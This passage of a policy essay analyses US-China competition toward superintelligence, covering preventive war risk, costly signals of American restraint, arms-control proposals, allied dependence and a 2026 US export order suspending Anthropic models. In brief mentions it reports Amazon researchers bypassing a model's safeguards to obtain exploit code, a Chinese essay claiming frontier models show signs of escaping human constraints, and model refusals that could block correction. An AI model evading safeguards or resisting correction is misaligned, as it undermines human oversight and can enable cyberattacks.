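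Inspection looks less promising than it did in December 2024, when they wrote. They expected a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. In 2026 the companies closest to superintelligence sell their models to both businesses and armed forces, and train the next models in the same kinds of data centres. An inspector would have to judge what a company was doing with its chips, which is harder than finding a secret laboratory.

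### Reasons to doubt a preventive war

Rendall and colleagues worry about war but give several reasons why it may not happen. Policymakers who have never seen a superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might fail to destroy the programme. Above all, both leading countries have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war with the other over activity that looks harmless. On this last point they cite Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash's 2025 RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

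In the example, c would probably be above 4 in any war that went nuclear, so no estimate of π would justify such a war. The danger is that a government might think it could keep the war small and the cost at 1 or 2. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and say it might do so again if the alternative were a rival with a decisive advantage. They think an attack would be especially likely if the other side's AI were plainly going through an intelligence explosion.

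Disbelief is also less likely to keep a rival from reacting than it once was. By the autumn of 2026, the American and Chinese governments had both begun to discuss superintelligence in public. That makes cooperation easier, but it also means that fewer officials in either government would ignore a report that the other side was about to build it.

A war would most likely start in Taiwan, because the island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes how China could move against Taiwan without invading. It could claim the right to collect customs duties on goods entering Taiwan and leave the United States to decide whether to fight. If this succeeded, China would gain political control over TSMC, which makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. Ferguson thinks the wars in Iran and Ukraine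 have left the United States short of munitions and therefore less able to deter such a move.

Controlling Taiwan's trade would do little to counter a fast American lead, because the chips already in American data centres would keep working. It would matter much more in a slow race, where the leader needs new chips every year. A rival that expected an intelligence explosion within months would have to target the data centres, which are on American soil.

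No Russian company is close to the frontier of AI, so Russia could not hope to catch up by itself and would depend more heavily on theft, Chinese technology and its nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman mention that Russian military planners have raised the idea of limited nuclear strikes. Rendall and colleagues suggest that weaker states losing ground may be the most tempted to let machines decide when to launch. Both are reasons to worry about how Russia would protect its nuclear deterrent if it thought American AI might defeat that deterrent.

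### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from August 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Ferguson compares those years with the period that began when Anthropic announced its Mythos model, though he admits the analogy is imperfect.

Stalin responded to the American bomb by ordering an all-out programme of his own within weeks of Hiroshima. The physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies inside the Manhattan Project supplied so much detail that the first Soviet bomb was largely a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Stalin also kept a large army in central Europe, within reach of America's allies. He took risks, above all when he blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, but he did not attack the United States to stop it from building more bombs.

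Waiting was the sensible choice for the Soviet Union because π was low, c was high and it had a realistic hope of catching up. The United States had about nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later. These were too few to be sure of defeating a country that had just survived the German invasion, so the Americans were not about to become unbeatable. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people and was in no condition to fight another great war. It also had good reason to expect a bomb of its own within a few years.

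Bargaining failed over a commitment problem, because each side asked the other to make itself vulnerable in return for a promise. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed that an international authority should control all dangerous nuclear activity, with inspections and with punishments that no great power could veto. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, with controls afterwards. A United Nations commission approved the Baruch Plan at the end of 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet agreement.

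The louder talk of preventive war came from the West. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Much of what Russell said at the time was a call to threaten war until Moscow accepted international control, but he was prepared for the threat to fail. The United States had a reason to attack before its nuclear monopoly ended, but the Truman administration did not. In the early 1960s, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, but again held back.

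An American government with a temporary lead in AI would also know that its advantage might soon disappear. Ferguson thinks Xi Jinping could reasonably suppose that Washington will strike before China has finished its military build-up, unless he has great faith in American self-restraint. Xi could reach that view from public sources. Anthropic said in May 2026 that Washington should aim to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Newspapers have credited AI with helping American forces hit more than 2,000 targets in Iran in four days. Ferguson believes such reports almost certainly exaggerate AI's role, but that they almost certainly frighten America's adversaries anyway.

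The American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 shows that a large military lead does not have to end in war. It is a weaker guide to a lead that grows quickly, because bomb production was slow and a few dozen weapons could not disarm an enemy. If AI turned a small lead into an overwhelming one within months, a rival would not have the four years Stalin had to catch up, or his confidence that he could.

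### How China has behaved

China so far seems to be trying to catch up, with few signs of a secret state project to reach superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues find neither the secrecy nor the strict technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people connected with the United States created almost all of the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. They also point out that the US government has not always acted as if it were in a race, since it has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling powerful chips to China.

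Chinese companies publish their best models, which a government hoping to surprise its rivals would not want. *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, a Chinese-language essay by Zhou Li (2026), presents this as a deliberate commercial path. Three leading companies, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu, released the weights of their newest models in 2026 and charge a fraction of what American companies charge for comparable ones. Zhou reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on a test of finding software weaknesses, ahead of both GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos 5. One test doesn't make the models equal, but Anthropic limited an earlier Mythos model to selected organisations because of its ability to find such weaknesses. A rival that can get this close to the leader within months has less reason to consider sabotage or war.

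Chinese AI companies have become more ambitious. The LessWrong article *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The writer's impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. If so, they may be working towards an intelligence explosion without expecting one, which would make them less likely to start a war over it or to prepare for it.

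Chinese officials have usually talked about nearer dangers than extinction. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), a column in The Straits Times, reports that when American fears of extinction rose in September 2026, China dismissed them as "fearmongering". The columnist thinks Beijing is more immediately worried that people will use AI to tear society apart. But China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published the same month, includes the risk of losing control of AI. The French policy specialist Nicolas Miailhe welcomed this in an interview with Zhang, *If AI Has a 20% Chance of Destroying Humanity, What Should We Do?* (2026). He wants the United States and China to agree on limits covering loss of control and criminal misuse, starting with ways to detect and report incidents.

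A much stronger warning appeared on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal. In *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop unexpected goals and could even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative publication.

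The essay's meaning for Chinese policy is harder to judge. The warning takes up one sentence in a long list of risks that also includes fake recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and power networks, and military systems that speed up a conflict by misjudging a situation. Qing Yuan does not call for a slowdown in AI development. He then attacks "certain countries" for repeated export controls and for making rules in small clubs outside the United Nations, and blames them for the lack of trust that makes cooperation on military AI difficult.

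On 27 November, Qiushi's website (2026) published a shorter article, *Building a Fair and Reasonable Global AI Governance System Together*, which left out the threat to human survival. It still demanded that AI always remain under human control, and proposed starting with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. It also opposed any country putting its own security above that of others.

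Chinese leaders may have begun to share the fear of losing control of AI, and the journal may be preparing officials for serious cooperation. Beijing may instead be bargaining, since a country that is behind gains from any agreement that slows its rival or frees the trade in chips. Both could be true. More Chinese safety testing, or a willingness to accept limits on Chinese laboratories, would be better evidence that the concern is sincere than another essay.

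### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and each meeting produced something on AI. After the Beijing meeting in May, they told officials to set up a channel for talks. On 20 September, in New York, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries set up a system for warning each other about AI incidents. They did not discuss export controls on chips, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

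Xi made a state visit to the United States later that week, and the two governments agreed to create the warning channel and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported a White House announcement that both sides would refer to AI as "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported the same two agreements but called the subject "artificial intelligence" in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

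Berkowitz notes that it was not clear which incidents would be serious enough to report through the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. An American company whose model escaped from a test might not want China to know, and a Chinese official might wait for permission from superiors. A warning that arrives after the other side has noticed the problem could increase suspicion.

Trump has also been inconsistent about how much cooperation he wants. A week after the September summit, he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star. But on 10 November, Bessent said the two countries would use the dialogue to share methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control, The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that the countries should have no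 illusions about their differences.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked for coordination on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that he said could hold AI back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail, according to jacquesthibs.

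These agreements mainly address the risk of misunderstanding. If an American system damaged Chinese networks by accident, a quick warning could stop Beijing from treating it as an attack, and human control over weapons would leave time for a telephone call. Neither measure solves the commitment problem, because neither limits what the United States could do with a much larger lead. The dispute over chips and export controls bears most directly on the size of the lead, and it was still unresolved when the leaders left Shenzhen, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

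## Whether rivals would believe an American promise of restraint

China would have less reason to fear an American lead if it believed that the United States would never use that lead to destroy it. Patell and Guest use "restraint" to mean a policy in which the leading state decides not to threaten other states' survival, even if its AI would make that easy. The leading state can still keep its lead and go on competing.

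The checks on an American president mainly protect Americans. Voters can remove a reckless president and Congress controls the money, as Americans who want their country to win the race often point out. But Chinese citizens can't vote in American elections, and a president might gain votes by humiliating China. A new government can also drop its predecessor's promises. Barack Obama's administration made a nuclear deal with Iran in 2015, and Donald Trump abandoned it in 2018, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in 2003 in return for better relations with the West. In 2011 American and allied air strikes helped rebels overthrow him. The order of June 2026 cut off foreigners, including people in allied countries, from two leading models.

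### Whether democracies keep their promises better

In "Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes" (1994), James Fearon argued that leaders who break a public commitment face "audience costs", a loss of support at home. Democratic leaders should face higher audience costs because voters can remove them, so foreigners should find their commitments easier to believe. Experiments support part of this argument. In "Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations" (2007), Michael Tomz found that Americans thought less of a president who threatened to use force and then backed down than of one who had stayed out from the start.

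For voters to make a promise of restraint believable, they would have to punish a president who attacked after promising not to. Jack Levy and colleagues found some disapproval of this kind in "Backing Out or Backing In?" (2015). Patell and Guest also cite a survey experiment by Takei (2025), who concluded that such punishment, known as audience costs, can make assurances believable. But Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a broken promise to an adversary if the United States seemed to benefit.

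Studies of real disputes are less favourable to democracies. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard (2011) found that audience costs rarely mattered in crises, because leaders avoid clear commitments and voters care more about results than consistency. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser (2012) looked only at genuine coercive threats and found that democracies' threats were no more successful than other states'.

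The evidence on alliances is mixed. Brett Ashley Leeds (2003) found that democracies were less likely than other states to break their alliance commitments, but that major powers were more likely to do so. The United States is both a democracy and a major power. Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel (2009) found that a new leader with different supporters made violations more likely in non-democracies but had little effect in democracies. But Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch (2004) found democracies less reliable when an ally went to war.

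So democracies may be somewhat better at keeping ordinary promises. But this research covers threats to enemies and promises to friends, made by governments that still needed other countries afterwards. A state with a decisive strategic advantage might not need them, and no historical data can show how a democracy would behave in that position.

### How a promise can expire

Leeds also found that states tended to break alliance commitments when their power or their domestic politics had changed since they signed. Patell and Guest expect advanced AI to make both problems worse.

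The power shift problem is a severe form of the commitment problem. How the United States behaves today is weak evidence of how it would behave once it is much stronger. Penalties can also stop being a deterrent, since a $1 trillion fine would be enormous now but might be trivial for an economy transformed by AGI.

The type shift problem is that a state's "type," the game theory term for its hidden preferences, can change. Here, the type is how much a state would want to use an overwhelming advantage. Elections bring in new leaders, and existing leaders can change their minds. Rivals may also expect the advantage itself to make Washington more aggressive, since no American official has ever had so much power.

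### Four ways to pay for a promise

A private assurance requires no sacrifice, so an aggressive government can give one as easily as a peaceful government can. A costly signal is an action that requires enough sacrifice to reveal a state's intentions or change its incentives. Patell and Guest take four kinds of costly signal from the political scientist Kai Quek.

| Signal | When the state pays | An example with AI | Main weakness |
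|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks the promise | The president publicly vows never to use AGI against another state's sovereignty. | Voters may forgive a broken vow, and foreigners may be too weak to punish it. |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | The government pays for research on making models obey written limits. | An aggressive state would pay too. |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | The government funds permanent monitoring of its own AI systems. | An aggressive state would keep paying until it was ready to attack. |
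| Reducible costs | Now, with a refund if it keeps the promise | The government leaves valuable chips in another country's hands. | The gains from attacking may exceed the deposit. |

Paying for the research in the second row is also weak evidence of restraint towards China, because developers and governments want obedient models anyway.

### When a signal works

Patell and Guest's appendix adapts models by Fearon and Powell to test these signals. The leading state knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but its rival does not. The game has three steps:

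1. The leader sends a signal that costs it *m*.
2. The rival attacks or waits. An attack costs each side *c*.
3. If the rival waits, the leader gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. Using it costs the rival V_B, which is more than *c*. An aggressive leader gains V_D, and a restrained one gains nothing.

If the rival waits and the leader holds back, both score zero before any signalling costs. Suppose *c* is 2, V_B is 10 and V_D is 20.

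When the leader ties its hands, it incurs the penalty *m* only if it breaks its promise. An aggressive leader still gains 15 by breaking it when the penalty is 5, but would lose 5 when the penalty is 25, so it then keeps its word. If *m* is at least V_D, both kinds of leader can make the promise and keep it, which game theorists call pooling. The rival never learns which kind of leader it faces, but it has no reason to attack either kind.

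Usually there is no separating signal, meaning one that only a restrained leader would send, because an aggressive leader does better by copying it. An aggressive leader that doesn't send the signal is attacked and gets a payoff of −2. If it copies the signal, it avoids the attack and can decide later whether to break its promise, so its payoff is at least zero.

There is one exception. An aggressive leader might dread leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because it expects the rival to catch up. If this would cost it *r*, a separating signal becomes possible when:

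r ≥ c and m ≥ V_D + c

With these numbers, *r* must be at least 2 and the penalty at least 22. An aggressive leader would then rather fight at once than bind itself, so the signal reveals the leader's intentions but results in war. Pooling is the better aim for policy because it keeps the peace with both kinds of leader.

Sunk costs can't distinguish a restrained leader from an aggressive one. A restrained leader would accept a sunk cost of up to 2, which is what it would lose in the war it avoids. An aggressive leader would accept up to 22, because it avoids the war and also gains the prize. Any sunk cost high enough to deter the aggressive leader would therefore also deter the restrained one. Instalment costs fail for the same reason. Reducible costs can work like tied hands, because the leader loses its deposit only if it attacks.

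A leader that is restrained today may become aggressive before it gains its advantage. If the probability of this is *p*, the rival waits only if *p* is at most c ÷ V_B, which is 20 per cent here. Patell and Guest give this as a reason why tying hands can fail, but in their model a penalty larger than V_D would also restrain an aggressive successor. A change of government is dangerous when the penalty is too small to do this, which is likely.

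### Why uncertainty makes reassurance easier

The 20 per cent limit assumes that the rival is certain the United States will gain a decisive advantage. In reality it would doubt whether such an advantage is possible and whether the United States would get it. If it put the chance of the United States gaining one at 25 per cent, its expected loss from waiting would fall by three-quarters. It would then wait even if it thought there was an 80 per cent chance that Washington would turn aggressive.

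A rival might also expect to catch up eventually, in which case American promises would have to last only until then. Patell and Guest think these doubts are realistic and that modest measures might therefore be enough to prevent a war.

In RAND's 2025 volume on the AGI race, Karl Mueller argues that a leading country should avoid overselling what AGI can do for its armed forces. Washington has limited control over this, because American companies attract investors by promising that AGI will transform the armed forces.

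### What Washington could do now

Assurances given in regular diplomacy are easy to make and not binding, but the talks can show whether American aims are changing and whether the other side believes what it is told about them. The president could also appoint officials with a record of caution about using force. Patell and Guest then consider changes to AI systems and the law.

A **model specification** is a document in which a developer sets out how a model should behave. The United States has already promised to respect other countries' sovereignty, for example in the United Nations Charter, and developers could write that principle into their specifications. But training doesn't always make a model follow its specification, and anyone with the weights can cheaply remove its refusals. After its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon would also struggle to convince Beijing that it would accept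 refusals made for China's benefit.

Special mechanisms on chips could prevent AI systems from having certain dangerous abilities, but they may take several years to develop. They would also leave a large gap, because a model that can't design weapons could still make scientific discoveries that people turn into weapons.

The US government could adopt internal rules that require an audit whenever someone removes a model's safeguards, limit access to the altered model, and allow changes to specifications only through a public process. These rules would slow an attack but not prevent it. The Pentagon could also stop hiding AI-derived weapons in "waived" programmes, which it discloses to only a handful of people in Congress. Announcing this change publicly, however, might alarm rivals by suggesting that such weapons were close.

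The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents often use limited force without its approval. The War Powers Resolution requires them to report to Congress within 48 hours and normally to stop within 60 days unless Congress approves. The Obama administration argued that its air strikes on Libya in 2011 did not count as "hostilities", and the Trump administration said it needed no approval to bomb Iran's nuclear sites in 2025.

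A law requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike would make it harder for one person to abandon restraint, but its wording would matter a great deal. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not have applied to an attack by AI-enabled weapons, which could involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. Congress would also have to tighten the rules on covert action, which let a president delay telling it about an operation or inform only eight of its leaders.

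### Guarantees that remove the option of attack

A stronger approach, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, would make an attack impossible. American AI would either lack the abilities needed to destroy another state or refuse to use them, whoever gave the order.

To trust an American promise of restraint, China would have to believe that every American system it knew about was safe and that no secret one existed. Checking for secret systems might require tracking large amounts of computing power inside the United States. RAND's newer "Freedom of Action" strategy calls for technology to verify possible agreements (Clark 2026, *Import AI 473*), but few such tools exist yet. The promise would also have to hold when AI helps build its successors, so each model would have to refuse to help create a new one without the same limits. Such refusals could be dangerous, because people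 may need to correct an AI system's goals, and the refusals could make bad principles permanent.

Three other proposals are just as speculative.

- **Escrow.** The United States could keep many of its chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could destroy them. Washington would have to leave the chips there indefinitely, since it could otherwise wait for their return and then attack. It might also seize them by force, or be so rich by then that it didn't care about losing them.
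- **Defensive shields.** Engineers could build weapons that fire only after an enemy attack. But a computer would have to recognise an attack, and either side might try to fool it. A missile that switches itself off in the rival's airspace would be simpler, because it needs to know only where it is. It couldn't retaliate either, though, so the United States would keep other missiles that could, and the rival would still fear those.
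- **Automatic degradation.** A switch could cut the power to military data centres if sensors detected an American first strike. The Iran deal had a similar mechanism, under which United Nations sanctions returned automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany triggered it in 2025. But that penalty fell on a weak state. An American version would have to work against the country best able to disable it, and a rival might set it off with false signals.

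Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely today to give up so much control, and they are not sure it should.

### Whether restraint gives away an advantage

Patell and Guest argue that restraint serves American interests, although some Americans would object that reassuring an adversary is a concession. A preventive war with China would be extremely damaging to the United States even if it won, and to make that war less likely, it would have to give up only the ability to destroy China's government. At times during the Cold War, the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a nuclear war.

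This is a good answer to the charge that restraint is a gift, but a less complete one for anyone who wants to use overwhelming power to deter China from attacking Taiwan. The United States could still threaten limited punishment, since restraint rules out only threats to China's survival. But China might exploit the promise by daring Washington to go beyond that. Patell and Guest also admit that once the United States could reliably bind itself, rivals might press it to make other, less reasonable commitments.

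Mueller points out that reassurance can conflict with defence, since leaving data centres vulnerable may calm a rival but also makes an attack easier. He adds that reputations change slowly, and that foreign governments will trust actions over words when the two differ. Rewards work best when they continue as long as the other side behaves well, so a steady exchange of technology might reassure China more than a single large concession.

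### Making second place survivable

Frelinger and Mueller propose a strategy that depends much less on trust. In nuclear strategy, a force "rides out" an attack if it can absorb it and still retaliate. Under their "AGI Rideout", the United States would develop ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI weapons and make its own AI industry harder to disrupt. The aim is for the United States to avoid disaster whoever reaches AGI first and to keep its options open afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

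A country that can survive being second has less reason to start a war to avoid being second. Mueller's chapter for RAND lists ways to protect an AI industry, such as hiding and hardening facilities, defending them against missiles and hackers, and keeping spare capacity in allied countries. Most of these measures don't threaten anyone, but the country has to pay for them in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever the country left unprotected.

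Rideout would make a Chinese attack less likely to succeed and an American one less tempting. But it would do little to calm China's fear of what the United States might do with a large lead; China would need its own defences for that.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND argues that the United States and China should formally commit not to attack each other's AI programmes. He accepts that there is too little trust for pledges to be enough, so each side should also watch the other closely, avoid falling far behind and prepare its society for AI-enabled attacks. He rejects the threat of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues rely on, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other without nuclear weapons.

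Mazarr's plan assumes that superintelligence will emerge gradually and unevenly, which would leave time to adapt. METR's evidence of faster progress at Anthropic in 2026 weakens that assumption. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* instead recommends that governments delay superintelligence until 2040 and create "mutually assured compute destruction". This would depend on both sides remaining vulnerable, whereas Rideout tries to make the United States less vulnerable.

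### An AI cartel

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same RAND volume as Mueller, think traditional arms control won't work for AI. Inspectors can visit a nuclear power plant without learning much about a country's other weapons. To check an AI model, they might need to see its algorithms, its training data and how it is used, which could expose military weaknesses and commercial secrets.

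Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose making military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI, without restricting AI itself. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would require military systems to carry a verifiable digital mark, run on distinct hardware or produce explanations that people can check. Members would audit each other and supply advanced military AI only to countries that followed the rules. The proposal is based on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate nuclear exports and restrict sales to outsiders.

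Companies might join the cartel for financial reasons. American chemical firms supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because staying outside it could have cost them $600 million a year in lost sales. Governments are also large customers for AI and could make membership a condition of their contracts. But the Pentagon also uses commercial models, so the separation between commercial and military AI that the cartel is meant to protect is already incomplete.

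A visible difference between military and civilian AI would help a rival judge what the United States was building. It wouldn't stop Washington from using a civilian model to invent a new weapon, or from attacking with weapons that everyone could see. Vaynman and Volpe also acknowledge that a cartel depends on demanding conditions. Members must be unable to keep a secret advantage for long or gain much from cheating, and the rules must not expose company secrets. Most importantly, reaching AGI first must not let one state eliminate its adversaries. If it did, the incentive to cheat could be too strong for anyone to join.

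## How allies would react to an American lead

Britain, France and Canada need to know whether they could still use American AI once it was far better than anyone else's, and what the US government would want in return. They don't need a promise that the US won't attack them. In June 2026 the US government showed them how quickly it could cut off their access.

### The ally's dilemma

In "The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics" (1984), the political scientist Glenn Snyder described two fears that come with any alliance. One is abandonment, when a partner doesn't help in a crisis. The other is entrapment, when a partner drags its ally into a conflict the ally cares little about. Reducing one fear tends to increase the other, because an ally that ties itself closely to its partner is harder to abandon but easier to entrap.

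With advanced AI, abandonment would mean losing systems that a country's banks, hospitals and armed forces had come to rely on. Entrapment could mean refusing Chinese suppliers to satisfy Washington, or hosting American data centres that a rival might want to destroy. Karl Mueller advises the United States to keep spare computing capacity in allied countries, which would protect the American AI industry partly by giving America's enemies targets on allied soil.

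Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues for "sovereign AI" strategies, which let a country influence, develop and use AI in line with its own interests. It also accepts that siding with a superpower can be the most rational choice for a state with serious security threats or little technical capacity. Such a state gets the best technology without paying to invent it. But it has few options if the superpower's priorities change, and it may have to adopt rules and values that its own voters dislike.

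### What an ally can do

The easiest response for allies is to accept dependence on the United States. Political scientists call siding with the stronger state bandwagoning. A country that already relies on American troops to deter Russia may decide that also relying on American AI adds little risk.

A more cautious ally could bargain for guaranteed access to American AI. Forethought, a research organisation, suggests three ways. A country could offer American companies sites for secure data centres, use so much American AI that cutting it off would be expensive, or buy large stakes in the companies. Forethought argues that most of what AI needs to produce economic value, apart from the AI itself, is outside the United States, so other countries could keep much of the gain if they had access.

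All three methods give the companies a reason to keep serving foreigners, but they give much less of one to the US government, which makes the decision. Anthropic had hundreds of millions of users when it received the June order, and its commercial interest in keeping them did not stop the government. A data centre on allied soil might help more if it held a copy of the model, because the host country could physically prevent the copy's removal. For the same reason, the US government might never let a copy leave the United States.

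An ally could build its own AI instead, but this is expensive, and Europe is far behind. Clemens Fuest, who runs Germany's ifo Institute, estimates that Europe controls less than 5 per cent of the world's AI infrastructure, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that several together could preserve some real choice.

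A domestic system doesn't have to match the American one to be useful as insurance. Suppose an ally gains 100 a year from American AI, and a domestic backup would cost 10 a year and provide 60 a year if the American systems disappeared. If *q* is the share of the year for which the ally expects to lose access, the backup pays for itself when:

60 × q > 10

The ally should therefore build the backup if it expects to lose access for more than a sixth of the year, or about two months. With one 18-day ban a year, it would lose about 5, and the backup would recover only 3 of that. If the ally could instead keep a downloaded open-weight model ready for 1 a year, and this provided 50, the cheaper backup would be worth having if the ally expected to lose access for just over a week a year.

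More powerful AI would make a backup to American systems both more valuable to allies and harder to get. If American AI were worth 1,000 a year to an ally, a backup a tenth as good would be worth 100. But keeping the backup even that close to a fast-moving frontier might cost far more than 10.

The last response is to bargain using something the leader needs. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Germany's Zeiss makes the mirrors inside them. Several allies therefore control production steps that the United States can't quickly replace.

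In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht, a policy analyst, proposes using this leverage to protect a joint allied AI project. He expects Washington to respond to the project with tariffs, less intelligence sharing, and limits on Nvidia chips and American coding agents. The allies would have to threaten to withhold or divert supplies such as ASML's machines.

That threat would work slowly because chipmakers would keep using the machines they already had, whereas the United States can cut off a model in an afternoon. ASML also depends on American parts, including light sources made in San Diego, which gives Washington some influence over where the company sells. TSMC is one of ASML's biggest customers, so an embargo would hurt Taiwan. The machines are probably more useful as an unspoken deterrent against Washington cutting the Netherlands off than as a weapon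 in an open dispute.

Leicht has also suggested that Europe could combine its industrial data and expertise with American frontier models. Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, objects that tying European industry to American laboratories would deepen the dependence it is meant to reduce. Her objection is strongest if Europeans would hand over their data at the start and have access only as long as Washington allowed it. An ally that kept control of its data and could change models would retain some bargaining power.

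### The order of 12 June

The United States had been sharing its most sensitive commercial model before it cut its allies off. In April, Anthropic gave a limited group of companies and institutions access to Mythos so they could find and repair weaknesses in their software. By June the programme, called Project Glasswing, covered about 200 institutions in 15 countries, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic's AI models further strains alliances* (2026). But Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) reported that no European bank had access and that the EU was still asking for it.

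On 9 June Anthropic released two new versions that shared an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for selected Glasswing partners. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company needed a licence before it could give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. The order made no exception for allies, foreigners living in the United States or Anthropic's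 foreign employees.

Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Checking each person who logged in would still have missed many users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that businesses had built the models into their own tools, which could pass on requests from foreign employees and contractors. The law firm describes the order as the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

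The order followed a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called this a narrow problem. Anthropic later found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. One was Kimi K2.7, an earlier model from China's Moonshot. If that finding is right, Washington was denying its allies an ability they could get from a Chinese company.

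Administration officials disagreed, saying that Amazon had raised the problem and Anthropic had failed to take it seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). They may also have worried more about what someone might find next than about this one technique. But that would not explain why they treated British defenders and Russian hackers alike. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked in the Trump administration, noted that the same government supported selling advanced chips to China, according to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026).

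The order also went through fewer checks than might be expected, given its effects on other countries. In a *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), published by Rep. Liccardo's office, members of Congress asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and the public, as the law on emerging technology requires. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary. Allies who expected the State Department or the Pentagon to speak up for them could not count on either being consulted.

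### What allied leaders said

Allied politicians drew similar lessons but differed widely in tone, and the French and Dutch reactions were among the harshest. Bruno Retailleau, a former minister running for the French presidency, said that a country dependent on others for technology could be "unplugged overnight" and compared AI with nuclear power. Christophe Grudler, a French member of the European Parliament, accused Washington of holding a "kill-switch". His Dutch colleague Bart Groothuis said Europe needed its own language models and open-weight models or it would face "digital colonization", according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*.

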